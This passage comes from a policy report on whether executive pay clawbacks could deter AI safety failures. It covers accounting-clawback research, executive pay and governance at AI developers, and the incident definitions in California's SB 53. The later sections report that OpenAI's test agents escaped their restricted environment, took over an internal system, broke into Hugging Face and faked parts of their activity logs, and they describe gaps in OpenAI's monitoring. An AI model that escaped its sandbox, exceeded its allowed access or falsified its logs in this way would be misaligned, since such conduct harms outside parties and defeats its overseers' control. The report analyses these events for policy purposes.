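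However, companies that choose a clawback may also be hiring better accountants or appointing stricter directors. Researchers can match companies by size, profitability and board independence, but not by how seriously their directors take the accounts. These studies also treat all policies the same, whether they require the board to act or only allow it to.

### Strong and weak policies

Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018), in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, come closest to testing design. They scored the policies of 1,534 non-financial American companies between 2007 and 2013. A policy scored higher if it covered more kinds of pay and more people, had a longer look-back period, obliged the company to act, or did not require proof of misconduct. They called a policy strong if it scored above that year's median and weak if it scored below. They then paired 249 companies that had adopted strong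 policies with 249 otherwise similar companies that had adopted weak ones.

| Share of company-years, in percent | Strong policy: before | Strong policy: after | Weak policy: before | Weak policy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated accounts | 10.7 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| First year of a misstatement | 4.9 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Change of chief executive | 12.0 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 |

Misstatements fell by more than half at companies with strong clawback policies and rose slightly at those with weak ones. Companies with weak policies did no better than similar companies with no clawback. Erkens and colleagues infer that the weak policies were for show.

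After adopting strong policies, companies also reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, and auditors charged them less than they would otherwise have done. Neither measure depends on a company restating its accounts, so these results make it more likely that the fall in misstatements reflects a real improvement. The fall alone could simply mean that executives had become reluctant to admit errors, since a restatement could cost them their pay.

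It is less clear that the clawbacks caused the fall in misstatements. A strong policy alone puts a chief executive's pay at risk for errors by people she does not control, so she should demand more pay, as a careful executive might to accept the $648,000 expected loss in the invented example. But pay grew by about $1.2 million less at companies with strong policies than at companies with weak ones. Erkens and colleagues therefore think companies probably adopted strong clawbacks alongside other reforms, such as better controls, that made errors less likely. They cannot separate the clawback's effect from the effects of those reforms. They also calculate that a hidden difference between the companies could make the fall in misstatements statistically insignificant if it raised the odds of adopting a strong policy by 63 percent.

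The study does not show whether a fixed trigger works better than discretion, because its score combines the duty to act with the policy's other features. A broad discretionary policy with a long look-back period could count as strong, and a narrow mandatory one as weak. The researchers repeated their tests with several versions of the score, but none measured the duty to act on its own. Even the strong policies had a median score of only 2.1 out of 5, against 1.5 for the weak ones.

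About half of the policies required the board to recover pay, which seems to contradict Fried and Shilon. The likely explanation is that many of these requirements applied only after misconduct, which 56 percent of the policies mentioned as a condition. Under such a policy, a board that does not want to recover pay can decide there was no misconduct. The two studies also covered different groups of companies.

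Companies did not have to disclose recoveries, so it is unknown whether strong policies led to more of them. Among companies that restated their accounts, those with strong policies paid their chief executives less afterwards. The lower pay could reflect recoveries, or tougher boards that would have cut pay anyway.

### Manipulation by other means

Executives can also respond to a clawback by changing how they manipulate profit. Instead of altering accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their debts, they can cut research or advertising just before the end of the year. Auditors may challenge an estimate, and correcting it could trigger a clawback, but they have no reason to object to a smaller research budget.

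Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, looked for this shift in data from 2000 to 2009 on 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks and 236 similar ones that had not.

| Measure, as a percentage of company assets | Change associated with a clawback |
|---|---|
| Profit added through accounting estimates, in years when estimates raised profit | Down 2.0 |
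| Manipulation through business decisions | Up 3.8 |
| Both kinds together, across all years | Up 2.6 |

The rise in the total is uncertain. If clawbacks had no effect, a result at least that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, or about 12 percent of the time after the researchers accounted for differences in executive pay. But the total clearly did not fall. The researchers found that 58 percent of the companies with clawbacks had replaced one kind of manipulation with the other, compared with 30 percent of those without.

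The shift occurred mainly at fast-growing companies and at those with many short-term investors, where executives faced the most pressure to meet profit targets. The business decisions raised profitability and share prices, but the gains disappeared after three years.

Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict this, and it is worrying for safety. Chan and colleagues measured cuts to research, advertising and overheads, not to maintenance. But an executive who needs savings could postpone replacing a valve as easily as she could cancel an advertisement, and neither would lead to a restatement. An AI developer would probably fund much of its safety testing from its research budget. An accounting clawback could therefore make an accident more likely.

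Erkens and colleagues found somewhat more reassuring results. Companies that adopted strong policies became less likely to only just meet analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign of manipulation by either method. But the researchers did not directly measure cuts to research spending, so executives may still have made them.

Boards can also weaken deterrence by changing how they pay executives. According to *Clawback enforcement heterogeneity and the horizon of executive pay*, companies with strong enforcement have shifted pay toward the short term, which offsets some of the clawback's effect. In the two-period model in *Clawbacks and Earnings Management*, a manager can distort an interim report. A stronger clawback can lead her to switch methods of distorting it, or to manipulate profit when she would not have under a weak one. This may be because the company trusts the interim figures more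 and bases more of her pay on them. Under a safety clawback, a shift toward short-term pay would also undo the benefit of deferral.

### From false accounts to accidents

The accounting evidence shows that having a clawback policy does not by itself make executives careful. If weak policies did not improve the accounts, which executives control fairly directly, they are unlikely to prevent explosions. Executives also shifted from one kind of manipulation to another, and they are likely to do something similar with safety, because they can always cut work that the trigger does not cover.

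The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to safety failures. A finance chief who decides not to inflate profit has largely prevented that misstatement, whereas an executive who approves a full maintenance budget has only made an explosion less likely. Accounting errors are also usually discovered sooner than a worn valve or a dangerous design. The strong policies mostly concerned false accounts, and only 8 percent of all policies in the study listed negligence as a trigger.

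Serious accidents are also too rare for the same kind of study. Erkens and colleagues had about 630 company-years of data after adoption for each type of policy. Misstatements occurred in roughly a tenth of those years, which was often enough to detect a fall by half. If serious accidents happened in one company-year out of 200, each group would have about three. A clawback that prevented half of them would leave one or two in its group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

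More recent evidence does not show which design changes what executives do either. The Australian figures that Guerdon Associates published in 2025 show how much boards cut bonuses after deaths, but not whether fewer people died afterwards. The American accounting rule had been in force for only about three years by late 2026, and many errors in those years' accounts may not have been found yet. The rule has also made it harder to compare companies with and without clawbacks, because almost every listed company now has one. Researchers could instead compare companies that the rule forced to adopt a clawback with those that already had a strong policy. That would help separate the effect of a clawback from the effect of having directors who wanted one, but only for clawbacks tied to accounting.

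Researchers studying safety clawbacks would do better to measure frequent events, such as overdue inspections, postponed maintenance and releases before testing is complete. They could compare how often these occur before and after a company adopts a safety clawback, and against similar companies without one. Inspectors or outside auditors would have to collect the data so that executives could not influence it.

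## What AI developers have adopted and disclosed

No clawback for safety failures has been found at Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta, or SpaceX (xAI's owner), though some may exist. OpenAI is private and publishes little about executive pay. The other five are listed, but press reports usually give a recovery policy one sentence at most, and a reporter summarising a long filing could easily omit a clause on misconduct.

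Companies sometimes present quite different terms as ways of holding executives to account:

- **The required accounting policy.** All five listed developers must have one under Rule 10D-1. It does nothing after a safety failure unless the accounts were also wrong.
- **A wider misconduct clause.** Most S&P 500 companies have one, so Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta may well too. Such a clause usually applies only if somebody broke a rule.
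- **A safety goal in the bonus.** Microsoft has one for cybersecurity. It can shrink the next bonus but cannot recover an old one.
- **A safety clawback.** This would let the company take back pay because of the failure itself. None of the six has announced one.

### The terms side by side

The table shows the accounting clawback policy that the listed companies must have. A wider clawback clause, if there is one, could cover other pay and other years.

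| Company | Recovery event | Who decides | Pay covered | Look-back period | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restatement | Exchange rule | Pay tied to a financial measure, apparently none so far | Three fiscal years, but nothing from before November 2026 | Executive pay and a brief description of the policy |
| Microsoft | Restatement | Exchange rule | Pay tied to a financial measure, including the cash bonus | Three fiscal years | Policy, executive pay and the security goal |
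| Alphabet | Restatement | Exchange rule | Pay tied to a financial measure, including shares that depend on shareholder return | Three fiscal years | Policy and executive pay |
| Meta | Restatement | Exchange rule | Pay tied to a financial measure, but Mark Zuckerberg has long taken a $1 salary and no bonus | Three fiscal years | Policy and executive pay |
| SpaceX | Restatement | Exchange rule | Pay tied to a financial measure | Three fiscal years, but nothing from before June 2026 | Its prospectus, with the policy to follow |
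| OpenAI | None required or announced | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Pay of its nonprofit's officers |

The dates for Anthropic and SpaceX matter because Rule 10D-1 covers only pay that executives receive while the company is listed. If either company found an error in its 2025 accounts, its executives could keep everything they received that year. Both must file their policies with their first annual reports, which should appear in early 2027.

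### What Anthropic pays its executives

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* summarises the filing's disclosures about Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Krishna Rao, the finance chief.

| Pay for 2025 | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Krishna Rao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
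| RSUs | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | None |
| Stock options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | None |
| Other, mostly personal security and a share buyback | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |

Rao's $14,000 was a retirement contribution. The items add up to the totals, so apparently none of the three received a cash bonus. Without a bonus, Anthropic has no formula to which it could add a safety modifier, so it would have to create a bonus first or attach a safety condition to the share awards.

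Those awards are time-vested equity. The 2025 options vested monthly during the year. One twelfth of the RSUs was due to vest in February 2026 and the rest quarterly after that, provided the company's registration for its share offering took effect. That condition almost certainly does not bring the awards under the accounting rule, because registration is not a financial measure like profit or share price.

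The required clawback could therefore recover almost no pay at Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of a non-cash charge on notes that convert into shares. If Anthropic later found that it had miscalculated the charge by $10 billion and restated its results, the executives would still owe nothing on the terms reported so far, because none of their pay depended on those results.

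If misconduct caused the error, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act might recover more from Dario Amodei and Rao. It would not apply to Daniela Amodei because she is neither chief executive nor chief financial officer, even though she had the same share awards as her brother and intended to sell as many shares in the offering.

In February 2026 each Amodei received another 2,374,010 RSUs and 1,431,490 options, and in July another 537,430 RSUs. Rao received 1,862,140 RSUs and 1,122,840 options in February. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives the offering price as $83. At that price, the 2026 awards were worth about $335 million to each Amodei and $228 million to Rao, after subtracting the cost of exercising the options. The RSUs, which make up most of that value, again depend on continued employment and the registration.

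The company could apply malus to the unvested part of these awards only if the award agreements allow it after a safety failure, and it is unclear whether they do. The only trigger press accounts mention for the recovery policy is a restatement, but equity plans often make awards subject to any recovery policy the company adopts later, and Anthropic's new plan may do the same.

Anthropic also forbids executives to hedge or pledge their shares, which would help a safety clawback.

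By contrast, the new agreements that all three executives signed in October 2026 provide severance pay. If the company dismisses either of the Amodeis without cause, or either resigns for what the agreement calls "good reason", that executive receives two years' salary and 12 more months of vesting on time-based awards. For the 2025 RSUs alone, assuming equal instalments, a year's vesting is about 572,000 shares, worth $47.5 million at the offering price. Rao would receive one year's salary and the same extra vesting.

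A board that wanted an executive to leave quickly after an accident could therefore give her millions of dollars in shares that it might otherwise have cancelled. The outcome depends largely on whether "cause" includes a serious safety failure and whether the company can recover shares after they vest. Severance agreements also often treat a large pay cut as a good reason to resign. If Anthropic's do, cutting an executive's salary after an incident might entitle her to resign with the full severance package.

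### Annual pay and the founders' shares

The Amodeis' pay is tiny compared with the value of the shares they already hold. At the end of September 2026, Dario Amodei had about 245 million Class A shares, according to the amended prospectus as reported by Financial Express. The figure includes some options and RSUs, and some shares he votes on behalf of others.

| Dario Amodei | Approximate value |
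|---|---|
| Pay reported for 2025 | $18 million |
| Shares he planned to sell in the offering, at $83 | $280 million |
| Awards granted in 2026, at $83 | $335 million |
| Shares listed in the prospectus before the offering, at $83 | $20.4 billion |

These rows overlap because the last one includes the shares he planned to sell and perhaps some of the 2026 awards. The other six founders each held between 241 and 244 million shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts the seven founders' combined stake at roughly $150 billion, but multiplying the listed shares by $83 gives $141 billion.

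On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. That fall reduced the value of Amodei's holding by about $3.5 billion, which is nearly 200 times his 2025 pay and far more than any clawback of annual pay could take back.

Founders already lose money when something goes wrong, but they may still need a clawback because they also gain when the company moves fast. Suppose releasing a model before its safety tests finish would raise the share price by 1 percent and add 5 percentage points to the chance of a serious incident. The release would earn Amodei about $204 million. If an incident led the company to cancel every award he received in 2026, the threat of cancellation would cost him only about $17 million on average.

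To cancel the gain, he would have to expect to lose about $4.1 billion, a fifth of his holding, in an incident. A 20 percent fall in the share price would cause that loss without any clawback. However, investors mark down a company for harm that will make it pay damages or lose customers. If most of the damage falls on people who cannot sue, the price may hardly move. A clawback could cover that harm, but only if it applied to the founders' older shares as well as their recent awards. The founders own those older shares outright, so the company would generally need their consent.

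Anthropic's founders may also become less exposed to the share price while keeping control. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each founder can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock they held at the offering before losing a say over the founders' special voting share. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares. A founder who gives away that much may care less about the share price and about losing pay.

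A clawback would matter much more to Rao, who did not found the company, than to either Amodei. When he joined in 2024, he received options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. On that schedule, about 5 million options, worth roughly $405 million at the offering price, were still unvested at the end of November 2026. Including his 2026 awards, somewhat less than half of his equity could still be cancelled if the agreements allowed it. For each Amodei, all RSUs and options granted since June 2025 make up about 2 or 3 percent of the holding.

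This limits how much a clawback can influence the most senior people. The founders have far more say over when a model is ready for release than Rao, who manages the finances, but they have the least to lose from the recovery of recent pay.

### Who would decide at Anthropic

Anthropic's compensation committee consists entirely of independent directors. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs it, according to Financial Express. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that he and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, are the two members of the board's safety and risk committee.

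Narasimhan could tell the compensation committee what the board knew before an accident. But like the directors on Boeing's safety committee, he might be judging a problem he was supposed to oversee. He joined the board in April 2026, so for now he could judge earlier decisions with some independence.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. They cast these votes through one special share, and four of them are enough to decide how to vote.

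NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then act against him. Its power over his pay is presumably also indirect. If the compensation committee refused to consider a clawback, the trustees could replace directors they had elected, but they have no reported power to order one themselves.

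Outside shareholders would have less influence, because the founders would presumably decide the advisory vote on executive pay, including the pay of the two founders who run the company. Requiring shareholder approval before the board could weaken a clawback would also add very little protection, because the founders could approve the change on their own.

The trust looks like the better safeguard, but its independence is also limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires every member of that committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of the board.

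### Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests its models and what safeguards they need. A breach of the policy would be an obvious basis for a pay penalty, since it is a decision that somebody made before any harm occurred.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in October 2024 let staff report suspected breaches anonymously and protected them from retaliation. Anthropic promised to investigate reports, take proportionate corrective action if they proved true, and keep the board informed. It did not define corrective action or mention executive pay. An employee who ignored the policy could presumably face ordinary discipline, up to dismissal, but the policy did not require the board to consider taking back a senior executive's shares.

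A pay penalty for breaching the policy would be a procedural trigger, and such triggers are usually weak because the company writes the procedure. Anthropic has rewritten the policy since 2024. A penalty might still be useful in stopping people from quietly skipping a test that the policy required at the time.

### Microsoft's security bonuses

Of the six companies, Microsoft has the best-documented link between executive pay and any kind of safety, though the link covers cybersecurity and not harm done by AI models. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a flaw in Microsoft's security to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The next month, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress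 with security.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 how the company would tie senior leaders' bonuses to cybersecurity. In the financial year beginning that July, one third of the individual part of each leader's bonus would depend on the compensation committee's assessment of their cybersecurity work. For the year then ending, the compensation committee would consider security without giving it a fixed weight.

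Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of his personal accountability for security. According to the company's 2024 proxy statement, he would have received about $10.7 million. The board paid him $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63 percent, to $79.1 million, because most of it was stock.

The cut halved Nadella's bonus but reduced his total pay for the year by only about 6.5 percent. He proposed it himself, just as David Calhoun chose to decline a bonus at Boeing. Other Microsoft employees may see the cut as a sign that Nadella took the failure seriously, but it is little evidence of whether the board would have cut his pay if he had not asked.

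The permanent security goal also puts rather little pay at risk. If the individual part makes up 30 percent of a bonus, the security goal's third of that part is 10 percent of the bonus. In the 2025 financial year, Nadella's cash bonus was about $9.6 million of his $96.5 million total pay, so a tenth of the bonus would have been roughly 1 percent of his pay. A complete failure on security could lead the committee to cut other parts of his pay as well, but the formula would not require it.

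The committee also uses its judgment to set the score. That is sensible for security, because a simple count of intrusions would give executives a reason to leave some undiscovered. But outsiders cannot easily tell a generous score from a deserved one. Nadella's larger bonus in 2025 is therefore poor evidence either way, since he may have improved Microsoft's security considerably and most of the bonus depended on other things.

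Another company could fairly easily use the same design for AI safety. Its committee might score an executive on whether model testing was finished before release.

### What OpenAI does not have to publish

OpenAI has no listed shares, so it does not have to adopt an accounting clawback, publish a proxy statement or hold a shareholder vote on pay. Outsiders do not know what its executives' share agreements say about recovering pay, who would decide whether to recover it, or whether anyone has lost pay after a safety failure.

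The nonprofit that controls OpenAI files a yearly tax return that lists what its officers earned. The 2023 return listed chief executive Sam Altman's pay as about $76,000. These returns appear long after the year they cover and omit most of the information needed to judge a recovery policy, such as vesting dates and the grounds for cancelling an award.

OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers. Its prospectus would have to describe executive pay, and the company would need the same accounting policy as its rivals. To recover awards made before the listing if a safety failure occurs, OpenAI would have to rely on terms already in the agreements or persuade the executives to accept new ones.

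OpenAI has had the power to take back vested equity, but it tied that power to whether departing employees agreed not to criticise the company. In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that they had to sign a lifelong agreement to this effect or risk losing their vested equity, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth.

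Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

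People signed even though OpenAI never carried out the threat. This is some evidence that the possible loss of vested equity can change behaviour, at least when people know exactly what will trigger the loss and can easily avoid it. A safety clawback differs in both respects, because an executive can behave carefully and still have an accident.

The dispute also makes a safety clawback harder to introduce at OpenAI. Read literally, Altman's promise rules out taking vested equity from anybody, including an executive who hid a dangerous test result. He was talking about departing employees who would not sign an agreement, so the company could reasonably say the promise does not cover safety clawbacks. But employees who remember the 2024 dispute would have good reason to ask who could lose shares under a new policy, and whether the company could use it against someone who spoke to a regulator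 or a journalist.

### Acting against a popular chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

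The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. They also had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, which was supposed to let them put safety first. Neither helped them once the staff were ready to leave. An independent review later found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. So the case does not show what would happen after an AI system had injured people, when staff might be angrier with the chief executive than with the board.

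Public pressure led several boards to take more pay from executives, most clearly at Wells Fargo. At OpenAI, people who stood to lose money if the chief executive left put pressure on the board in his favor. A board that tried to recover pay at an AI developer might face pressure from politicians and the public to impose a penalty, and from employees with unsold shares to settle the matter quickly and keep the company's leader.

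Recovering a chief executive's pay is a smaller step than dismissal. The executive stays, and the value of everyone else's shares need not change, so employees would have much less reason to revolt. But the executive might resign in protest, or the board might not try to recover the pay because it expects a resignation.

That fear grows with the company's value. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Even if the board could recover the whole $335 million that one of the Amodeis received in 2026 awards, shareholders would be worse off if the attempt reduced the company's value by more than about 0.02 percent. A director who thought only about the share price would therefore almost always let the executive keep the money.

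Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as shareholders' financial interests. The trustees who elect most of the directors own no shares in the company. These are advantages over an ordinary board, though nobody has yet tested them in a dispute over pay.

When investors asked in 2023 whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel told them it could not, meaning that they need not fear a sudden dismissal followed by chaos. The structure that reassured investors also makes the founders harder to discipline, because the founders control the general shareholder vote and many of the employees who might support them also own shares.

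In the 2023 dispute, OpenAI's directors gave a vague reason and no evidence, so employees had little basis for taking their side. A board trying to recover pay would be in a stronger position if it could point to an incident named in its policy and a written finding about it. With a fixed trigger, it could also say that it had no choice. Even so, a clawback would have recovered little from Altman. He had told the Senate in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and his entire reported pay for the year was $76,000.

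### Pay after the incidents of 2026

No developer appears to have announced a pay cut or clawback over an AI safety incident in 2026, even after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The lack of an announcement is little evidence of how OpenAI responded, because the company could have cancelled an executive's awards without telling anyone, or never have discussed doing so.

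Anthropic's prospectus gives slightly more information. In its first risk factor, as quoted by Mint, the company discloses that its models have already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed. According to the pay section, the Amodeis' salaries rose to $1.38 million during 2026, and they received new shares in February and July. Press summaries mention no pay reduction. But the February awards came well before the summer, and the board may not have finished judging the year. An incident also does not by itself establish that an executive was at fault.

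The first useful evidence should come in 2027. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX would normally disclose their executives' 2026 pay that spring, and Microsoft usually reports in October for the year to June. These disclosures would probably show a cut to a named executive's bonus, but might not show a decision to leave pay alone.

Those reports may also become less detailed. If the SEC adopts its November 2026 proposal, Anthropic could eventually stop reporting Daniela Amodei's pay. These companies already don't have to disclose the pay of their heads of research and safety unless those people are among the few highest-paid executive officers. Shareholders might therefore never learn whether a board took back most of those leaders' shares after a serious incident, or none.

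## A worked recovery policy for an AI developer

None of the six developers has announced a safety clawback, so a board that wants one has no example in its industry to copy. The board could consider four triggers: an incident that California law defines as critical, a breach of the developer's own safety framework, an override of a required pause, and late or false reporting. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of all four because it was serious, it injured nobody, and OpenAI has published a detailed account of it.

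### Critical safety incidents under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American safety law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

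The enacted text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
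4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

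These thresholds are very high for a pay policy. If an unsupervised model did $900 million of damage in a cyberattack and injured nobody, the first three definitions would probably not apply. They also would not cover the death of a patient because a chatbot gave her the wrong dose, unless the developer had lost control of the model.

SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition above governs reports to the state. The one in the whistleblower protections covers a wider range of models and includes unauthorised access to weights that causes only property damage. A policy that refers only to "a critical safety incident under SB 53" would leave lawyers to argue over which definition applies. The drafter should copy the chosen wording into the policy, which would also stop a change in the law from altering an executive's contract without her agreement.

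It is unclear who would certify such an incident, but in practice the developer does so by reporting it. A developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Cal OES reviews the reports, but SB 53 does not require it to decide whether an event qualifies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summaries that Cal OES must produce from 2027 will be anonymous. If a report automatically triggered a clawback, executives would have a strong reason to conclude that no report was due.

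The law may soon change. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include cutting the 15-day limit to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that developers must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), and legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December.

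### Three triggers based on conduct

**Breach of the safety framework.** SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Developers can change their frameworks, but they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework is therefore a better basis for a trigger than an internal procedure that executives could change quietly.

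Breaches are hard to establish, however. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disputed this, and the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A pay committee could not sensibly cancel shares over a disputed accusation, and a court ruling could take years. Executives who stood to lose pay for breaching the framework would also have a reason to keep it vague.

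**Override of a required pause.** This trigger would apply if an executive continued or restarted work that the developer's rules required it to stop. The executive fully controls that decision, and the developer's logs should record when the work stopped, when it restarted and who approved it. The main objection is that some overrides are sensible, for example when an alert turns out to be false. The policy could allow an override that a named safety official approves in writing beforehand. Executives may also respond by ensuring that the rules require very few pauses.

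Newsom's recommendations would let state officials order a developer to halt a dangerous model immediately. It would be easy to certify that a developer had defied such an order, but California does not have this power yet.

**Late or false reporting.** SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A pay policy could use the same test. Lateness is harder to define, because it depends on when the developer discovered the incident and what it understood at the time.

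An outside auditor could certify most of these events. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes two bills that Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. But auditors have reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. One of the November recommendations is that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Until it does, a developer could let its independent directors choose the auditor for a fixed term of several years, so that executives cannot threaten to replace it.

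### Testing the triggers on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got around those restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their tests. The dates below come from that account and OpenAI's longer technical report.

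| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to a test. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system, and shut the system down |
| 7 July | The tests resumed |
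| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, linked it to Hugging Face, told the company and made a public statement |

A trigger based on SB 53's definition would probably not have applied. On 10 August a Cal OES official told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had come to a less definite view in July. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. For the fourth, they thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI and that the test was arguably not designed to provoke such behaviour, but they doubted that the breach demonstrated a materially increased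 catastrophic risk. They also note that New York and Illinois use the same definition, so borrowing either state's would not solve the problem.

Both opinions came before the detailed reports of 26 August. Mission Local describes METR's finding that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI wrote that current models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which somewhat supports the claim of increased risk. But a Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A committee that clawed back pay under this definition could expect a lawsuit contesting every part of it.

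The framework trigger would not clearly have applied either, because OpenAI does not appear to have concluded that it broke its safety framework. The gap in its monitoring was still serious. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

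The pause trigger could have applied only if a rule required a pause, and OpenAI does not appear to have had one that covered the alert of 27 June. It has since told responders to stop the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can approve a restart. Under such rules, the June alert and the restart on 7 July would at least have raised the question of whether the trigger applied.

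Whether the disclosure counts as late depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, two days after it detected the suspicious activity (OpenAI, 2026). The delay was 24 days if counted from the alert of 27 June, and about eight weeks if counted from the observations in late May. But the breach of Hugging Face had not yet happened in June, so nobody could have reported it then.

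| Trigger | Would it have applied? | Main objection to it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Probably not, and Cal OES thought not | Three of its four parts require serious harm first |
| Breach of the framework | Not established | Disputed, slow to prove, and rewards vague frameworks |
| Override of a required pause | Apparently not | Rewards a developer for having few pause rules |
| Late or false reporting | Not if the clock started on 19 July | Discovery is hard to date |

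Executives could therefore have kept their pay under all four triggers after an event that OpenAI itself called a "warning shot". A policy needs another trigger for serious intrusions that injure nobody.

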